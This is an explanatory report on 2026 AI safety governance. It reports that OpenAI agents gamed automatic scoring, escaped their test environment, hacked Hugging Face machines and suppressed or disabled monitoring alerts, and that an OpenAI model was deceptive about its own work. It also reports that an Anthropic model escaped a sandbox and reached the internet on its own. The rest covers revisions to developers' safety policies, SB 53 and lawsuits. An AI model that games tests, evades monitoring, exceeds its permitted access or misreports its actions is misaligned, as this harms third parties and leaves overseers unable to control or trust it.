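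On the same day, METR published its own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. A single agent issued about 10% of all the assignments posted while it was active.

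The agents were originally trying to cheat on the test. Many believed their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring system. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among its explanations. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, had objected in July to calling the models "rogue", because OpenAI had given them the task and the access, and had rewarded the wrong thing.

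The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own products or customer data. OpenAI had no general legal duty to tell the public, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI's disclosure was partly voluntary.

### Disclosure after July

OpenAI has since disclosed much more. Its public record of such incidents, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, describes the July attack as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has found from its models. In September OpenAI published a framework for deciding what to disclose and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

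*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI and other AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

Anthropic has also disclosed a containment failure. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then went further and reached the wider internet on its own. This was milder than the Hugging Face attack, since the researcher had asked for the escape and KQED mentions no damage to another company.

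When KQED published its article in July, only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed none, but KQED points out that this doesn't mean none had happened. Wang and colleagues gave companies lower scores for silence, but a company that stays silent about a containment failure avoids criticism unless somebody else finds out.

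### The pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its own work several times in 2026. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

A larger pause began in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

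OpenAI set its own standard for restarting. It said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. This standard is fairly modest, because it does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit and it depends on the monitors working. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

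The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

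During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that in tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user for permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

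In this case, OpenAI's internal tests found a fault and the company held back the product, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure. This is probably the best evidence in 2026 that self-governance can stop a release. But OpenAI already had a new flagship to sell, GPT-6 Astra, launched less than a month earlier, and it hopes to train later models from the same base. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business.

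### What the consequences cost

Press criticism was probably the mildest consequence for OpenAI. David Krueger, who runs the campaign group Evitable, refused to praise it for disclosing the Hugging Face attack and said he would celebrate when it stopped putting his life at risk. But Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same, an indictment or sanctions would eventually have followed.

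Other AI companies didn't punish OpenAI either, and the debate quickly moved from its conduct to what other developers should be allowed to release. Within a week of the disclosure, many companies had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban models with published weights, and dozens had formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. OpenAI signed the letter too (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*).

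Employees knew about the danger before outsiders did, but they couldn't make the company act. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no new security measures followed. The New York Times first reported this, and Marcus (2026) quotes its story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. If the account is accurate, the warning had no consequences for OpenAI when it arrived and became embarrassing only after the attack.

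Customers could do more damage by leaving, but they are more likely to react to a fault in the product they use, such as a model that deletes their files, than to weak oversight inside a laboratory. The July incident didn't interrupt OpenAI's products, and a business that buys access to a finished model can't directly see how carefully the developer tests the next one.

OpenAI's own changes include new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If OpenAI keeps the monitoring, it will probably cost more in the long run than an 11-day pause. But OpenAI can reduce it later, and outsiders might not notice.

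How much a pause hurts a developer depends partly on its competitors. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by releasing no new top model until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. He argued that Anthropic could do this because it was ahead. A company that is behind would find the same pause much harder to justify to its investors.

When pausing is expensive, a company also has a reason to decide that no pause is necessary. Anthropic's original framework required it to slow down if a model crossed certain thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, later said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But Anthropic's own staff judged whether a model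 had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, the company dropped the commitment to pause.

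## What happens when the rules themselves are rewritten?

Anthropic openly dropped its commitment to pause, publishing a long explanation with the new version of its policy. Other changes are harder to notice. A developer can publish a new version without mentioning that it has removed a promise. It can keep the text and explain elsewhere that the words don't mean what readers had assumed, as OpenAI did in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It can also change a rule after breaking it, or just before it would have broken it.

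These kinds of change overlap. A company can give good reasons for loosening a rule in the same week that the rule would have started to burden it. Outsiders then have to judge the reasons and the timing separately.

### Anthropic's early revisions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models at the time were at ASL-2, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

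Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy. In the entry for October 2024, when version 2.0 took effect, the company listed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, and left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one field, it didn't design its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required.

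Version 2.0 doubled the interval between evaluations to six months, because Anthropic thought the old deadline led to rushed tests. It also replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, since nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. Anthropic had broken both rules before it loosened them. It considered the risk minimal in all four cases, and the three-day delay was probably harmless. The public knows about these breaches only because Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and published the result.

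In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Setting the next limit early prevents a company from fitting that limit to a model it has already built. Anthropic removed this promise in version 2.1, in March 2025. Its reason, given in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. On its website, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new promise, but not the one it replaced.

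In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's newsletter article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company still hadn't fully defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and Anthropic later added that it did have capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 policy had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to a threshold. Anthropic could also argue that it had never definitely reached ASL-3, because it applied the protections to Opus 4 as a precaution.

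Eight days before that release, Anthropic had changed a footnote about its ASL-3 security standard, which covers the protection of a model's weights against theft. The standard already didn't require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who work for a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 extended this exception to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that amateurs who want help with a biological weapon are more likely to trick a model into answering than to get hold of stolen weights, and that only a "relatively small number" of employees could steal a model.

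The change log doesn't show how small that number is. A hacker who takes over an employee's account may gain that employee's access, so the exclusion could matter for outside attacks too.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its security met the old standard. If it didn't, the company would have been in breach as soon as it needed ASL-3 protections. If it did, the revision only made later compliance easier. A developer may understand a risk better as it gets closer, so a late change isn't proof of bad faith, but eight days gave critics very little time to object.

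### Version 3.0 and the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed this language in February 2026 and turned some of the strictest safeguards, such as protection of model weights against theft by states, into recommendations for the whole industry. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

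Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic will match them before going ahead.

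The older commitment had exceptions too. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the policy's first version. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global disaster. From 2024 Anthropic could loosen its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers believed the commitment to pause was binding. Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less, but under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and raises them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

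Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would carry on and Anthropic would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. It also cites the pressure to play down what a model can do, which Karnofsky described.

Critics accept some of this but still think the change did damage. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that governments won't react the same way to a report in which a developer finds an unacceptable risk but defends the release anyway. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without Anthropic's new reporting.

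They reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the document. Anthropic kept its existing protections and began publishing Risk Reports, which explain its decisions to proceed and can cover models that only its own staff use. Some later revisions also added oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, the power to request outside reviews of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

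The debate about the pause drew attention away from another change. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model pursued goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the duty attached to it, and kept only a higher threshold, for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic was still examining the danger, and published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

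Anthropic has since revised the higher threshold twice. In July it specified that steady overall progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic's policy uses a different measure, but the two are close enough that the wording could decide whether the company has crossed the threshold. The Financial Times reported that month that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's AI-written summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

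On Anthropic's first day as a listed company, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. This sounds much like the commitment the company dropped in February. But he made the promise in a speech, and Anthropic can abandon it without a board vote.

### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and published a list of changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the list left out a change to its testing commitments. According to him, OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions someone has trained further for a particular purpose. This matters because such training can weaken a model's refusals or bring out abilities the original didn't show.

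OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. If it keeps that promise, outsiders will at least know when it uses the clause. But clauses like this and Anthropic's make each developer's safeguards depend on what other developers do. After one careless release, several companies can lower their safeguards under their own policies, and each company that does so can give others grounds to do the same.

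In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the framework dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. OpenAI said the attack was not the only reason for the new measures.

A company that rewrites its thresholds while its models are reaching them could easily raise them to keep the models below. OpenAI instead applied its existing threshold to GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra*, which the company published on 1 September, classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by early December.

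OpenAI changed its practices before it changed the framework. It introduced monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, OpenAI describes safety reviews at each stage of a model's development and says it doesn't give models live internet access during frontier training. These rules are stricter than those OpenAI seems to have followed in the spring. But as long as they appear only in blog posts, the company can relax them without amending its framework.

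The people who apply a framework can also change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the newspaper is right, a reader who compared the framework's text in June and August would have found no difference.

### China's standard, from draft to draft

The Chinese safety standard went through two rounds of public feedback. TC260 published the first draft on 11 October 2023 and issued the technical document in February 2024. A draft of the national standard followed on 17 May 2024, and the final version took effect in November 2025. Companies could therefore see the likely rules and object to them long before they had to follow them.

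The 2025 standard has the same pass marks as the first draft. The changes were to what providers had to do around the tests, and many of them first appeared in the second draft.

| Subject | Draft of October 2023 | Draft of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Building on a model that nobody has filed | Forbidden | No such rule |
| Important updates to a model | Reassess the model and file again | Reassess the model in-house |
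| Errors in answers | Answers must not contain any | Use technical measures to reduce them |
| Faces and other biometric data | Written consent | No special rule beyond the one for sensitive data |
| Use by children | Daily limits on conversations | Guardians can set up measures against addiction |
| Chips and software | No rule | Assess whether the supply is secure and stable |

The change to the rule on updates probably matters most for safety. Under the first draft, a company that significantly upgraded its model would have had to go back to the regulator. The Standardization Administration of China asked only for a new in-house assessment, and the 2025 standard is similar. The rule on errors also became easier to meet, but no developer could have met the original because every chatbot makes mistakes.

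Publishing drafts doesn't guarantee that the public sees every change in advance. The passage on long-term risks, such as AI that copies itself, was not in the October 2023 draft. TC260 added it to the finished document of February 2024, so nobody outside the drafting process had a chance to comment on it first. By May, it was missing from the main text of the next draft. That draft doesn't list its changes, so readers have to compare the documents to find them.

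The standard contains only some of the requirements a company must meet. Provincial offices also give applicants their own guidance, much of it unpublished. An office can start asking harder questions or demanding another document, and only the next applicants will find out. They may not know whether the rule has changed or they met a stricter official. Guides such as Sabio's record some of this history, but consultants see only their own clients' cases.

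China gives more notice than Western developers when it changes its written standard, but much less when an office changes what it expects in practice.

### How outsiders notice a change

An outsider can start with the developer's own records. Anthropic's history page lists eight versions of its safety policy, from 1.0 to 3.3. For four of the seven revisions, the page links to a redline, a copy that marks every addition and deletion. There is no redline for version 3.0, the largest revision, but the older texts are still online, so anyone can compare them.

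Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on policy changes. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) page keeps a record of goals that it has completed or significantly changed. For example, Anthropic set a goal in February for finding ways around its own safeguards, completed it on 6 October and took it off the active list on 19 October. Readers can still check the original wording and deadline to see whether the company made the goal easier.

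Summaries are less reliable than full comparisons because the company decides what to put in them. Anthropic's web summary left out the dropped promise about ASL-4, and OpenAI's list reportedly left out the testing commitment. After publication, Obsolete had to clarify that a redline on Anthropic's page did discuss the dropped promise. An ordinary reader would probably have missed that discussion, given that a journalist writing about the change needed a clarification.

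Developers can also delete or replace old pages, so outsiders need independent copies. Web archives such as the Wayback Machine store dated copies that the developer doesn't control, and CSET's translations link to archived copies of both Chinese drafts. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project follow developers' policies and publicise changes. Both methods depend on somebody having saved the earlier text, so they work poorly for short-lived pages that nobody expected to matter.

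Outsiders can also miss a change if they watch only one of a developer's documents. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, a Frontier Governance Framework and a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the update, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

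None of these methods detects a change in how a company or an official interprets a rule whose wording hasn't changed. To detect that, outsiders need to see decisions as well as rules. A system card shows some of a developer's decisions, but China publishes almost nothing comparable about individual filings.

### Would a fixed policy be worse?

Developers defend their revisions by saying that a policy nobody can change would soon be useless. Anthropic calls its policy a living document. The company needed to be able to change its sixfold safety margin, because it had promised to measure something that nobody knew how to measure. China's first draft, which banned all errors, would also have been a poor permanent standard.

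Williams and Freund apply this defence to Anthropic's commitment to pause. The company could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the commitment and say why, because if Anthropic would not really have paused, outsiders are better off knowing.

This is a good argument for allowing revisions and for being honest about them. But a company can use it to excuse almost any retreat, because it can always say it would not have kept the promise anyway. Obsolete draws a useful line between clarifying a detail and going back on a commitment, though the company usually decides which it has done. Anthropic, for example, called its change to the insider rule minor.

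The defence also doesn't justify letting a weaker rule take effect immediately. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. It could apply stricter rules at once, delay weaker ones by a month or two, and keep the old rules for any model it has already begun to test. Critics would then have time to respond, and the company could no longer loosen a rule just before it would restrict a model. The company would lose some flexibility to react when a competitor suddenly releases something dangerous, but it could announce an exception and defend it. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish and justify important changes to their frameworks, but not in advance.

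## Can governments hold a Western developer to its own policy?

California can, at least in law. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has made it illegal for a large AI developer to break its own published safety framework. But when the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took OpenAI to court in November, he brought both claims under older laws that apply to any business.

### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature first passed a bill that would have required safety tests of some models before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI and other large technology companies had fought the bill, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, then wrote SB 53, which relies on disclosure instead. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

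SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

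| Duty | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Cover ten subjects and review the document every year |
| Follow it | Keep to its own text, whether or not a breach harms anyone |
| Justify changes | Publish the new text and the reasons within 30 days of an important change |
| Report on each new model | Summarise its risk assessments, and the role of outside evaluators, by the time of release |
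| Report critical safety incidents | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Avoid misleading statements | Say nothing materially false about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework |

The ten subjects include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards attached to them and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer must also explain how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A misleading statement doesn't break the ban if the developer made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

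The duty to follow the framework is the biggest change. During the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards, Fortune (2026) noted that such commitments were now legally binding. If Bonta brought a case, a judge would decide what OpenAI's wording meant, and would consider the company's reading as only one of the arguments.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project can report a suspected breach to him, but he decides whether to sue. The law protects employees who report dangers. No official can reject a developer's safety framework for being too weak, so a developer can loosen a rule, publish its reasons and follow the looser version.

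### What a violation costs

Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

The maximum penalty would be higher for several violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. A court could treat OpenAI's missing risk tiers as one continuing violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as twelve separate violations (four kinds of risk in three releases), with a maximum of $12 million, which is a little over two and a half hours of OpenAI's revenue.

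Chinese regulators can suspend a model or delay a release, but SB 53's penalty section doesn't give California those powers. A court finding that OpenAI had broken the law might still hurt the company more than the fine would, especially with investors, because OpenAI is preparing to list its shares. As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53.

### Why the Hugging Face attack reportedly fell outside the law

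SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report the July attack. KQED reports that the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. According to The Next Web, Politico reported that the attack also fell outside the enforcement rules.

The text of SB 53 leaves slightly more room for a case against OpenAI than this. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion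 doesn't apply because the evaluation wasn't designed to make the agents deceive OpenAI. The prosecutor would still have to prove the deception and the higher risk.

In October, OpenAI disclosed that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, which may be a better candidate for a reportable incident. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply. Developers report incidents to the state, not the public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported this one.

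Politico's account of the enforcement rules may also be too broad, because a developer can break its framework without hurting anyone. If OpenAI's published framework promised secure test environments, the July attack could be evidence of a breach. But it would be hard to find a promise that clearly covered the test.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law it had once declined to support. It wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct during the debate over the bill, welcomed the request. He said the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to policymakers.

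OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering only model conduct capable of both bypassing a third party's security and compromising that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, since the agents downloaded private code. An agent that took over somebody's computers just to use their processing power might not qualify. An attack on OpenAI's own systems would not, even though losing control of those could be at least as dangerous.

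The legislative session was almost over when OpenAI made its request, and Politico said it was unclear whether the amendments could pass in time. OpenAI didn't say whether it would monitor models during training if the amendments failed.

### California's case against OpenAI

In August, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to continuing to work with his office.

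Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

On 16 November Bonta filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, which is the non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out the complaint's two claims.

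One claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to prevent a breakout. He says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

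For the Unfair Competition Law claim, Bonta has to prove only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive, not that anyone lost money by believing them. OpenAI could answer that the statements were too general to be false, or that it had openly described how it tests models without their usual safeguards. Bonta would have a better chance of winning if the assurance were more specific.

The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. This claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises, so a developer that had never published a safety policy could face it too.

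OpenAI can make a fairly good case that its tests had social value, because safety frameworks call for testing dangerous capabilities. A developer that never measured its models' hacking skills would avoid this kind of accident but know much less about what it was selling. But Bonta objects to how OpenAI ran the tests, and a court could require better containment without discouraging testing.

The complaint also revealed that OpenAI had told Bonta's office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls these "known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that they are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one attack that California describes, agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Others reached foreign government databases containing health information.

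### What California wants, and where SB 53 comes in

Besides court-ordered changes and the surrender of profits, Bonta wants OpenAI to return any money or property gained through unfair competition, and each defendant to pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, about as much as OpenAI earns in five minutes.

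The number of violations could be much higher if it included misleading statements. In 2022, in *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the courts counted the company's huge number of marketing communications separately. OpenAI's website reaches far more people than a brochure, though a court might count a web page as a single statement.

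A court order could matter more than any of these sums. A judge could, for example, require OpenAI to confirm that a test environment is isolated before each dangerous test. OpenAI would be defying the court if it ignored that requirement, and it couldn't change the requirement by publishing a new version of its framework.

Neither of the two claims is brought under SB 53, and the complaint's title page doesn't list it. SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly, because a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta probably preferred the older laws for practical reasons. They apply to false assurances about ordinary security as well as catastrophic risk, they let a judge order changes, and they don't require him to show that the July attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

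OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out is a weak defence against either claim, because the state can sue one company first even if several endanger the public.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. Bonta's latest public statement appears to be his 22 November newsletter, in which he wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

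### Other American authorities

Other states reacted to the Hugging Face attack before California sued. In a joint letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and a coalition of other attorneys general criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. They told the company to stop such tests until it could show they were safe, and to protect employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

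A letter like this doesn't oblige OpenAI to do anything, but Alabama followed it with a subpoena, which is legally binding. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on 21 August that the state was looking for violations of its consumer protection laws, including its deceptive trade practices law.

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT does to its users, according to the Associated Press. Florida's attorney general, for instance, accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. These cases concern a finished product, but they also rest on comparing a company's public assurances with its conduct.

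An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about its safety practices. For a first offence under its general ban on deception, it normally obtains an order against the company and can seek fines only if the company later breaks that order, so a large penalty could take years.

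New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but tougher in some ways. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no developer could have been penalized under it in 2026.

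A federal law could still override these state laws. The Next Web reports that the Trump administration has tried to stop states from acting alone and that Congress is deadlocked. OpenAI wants states to adopt compatible rules that would eventually become a national standard.

### The European Union

The EU can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

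Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks whatever their own frameworks say. If a developer follows its framework under the EU's code of practice but the framework is inadequate, the Commission can still ask whether the developer has met its duties under the Act, while SB 53 gives California no equivalent power.

The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so an attack by an unreleased model could raise a problem similar to the one in California. By early December, four months after the Commission received these powers, it doesn't appear to have used them to fine any developer.

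### OpenAI's promises on restructuring

OpenAI also accepted conditions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. In return, they agreed not to oppose its plan to turn its business into a more conventional company. Both attorneys general have power over charities, and OpenAI's non-profit controlled the business.

Some of the conditions concern safety. The non-profit kept control of the company and kept its safety committee, which can require safeguards or stop a release. When the company's directors decide safety questions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

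These promises are harder for OpenAI to drop than its framework, because it made them to officials who could take it to court. But they mostly specify who decides and on what grounds. They don't define an unacceptable risk, so OpenAI could follow the required procedure and still make a terrible decision.

A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI before the company sells shares to the public. It wants him to examine whether the foundation's governance and record of keeping its commitments provide enough independent oversight, according to a press release from the Economic Security Project. Neither California nor Delaware appears to have sought a penalty for breaking the agreement.

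| Route | What the authorities can impose | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| California's lawsuit | Court orders, surrender of profits, $2,500 per violation | No ruling |
| Other states' action on the July attack | Depends on each state's consumer law | A joint letter and at least one subpoena |
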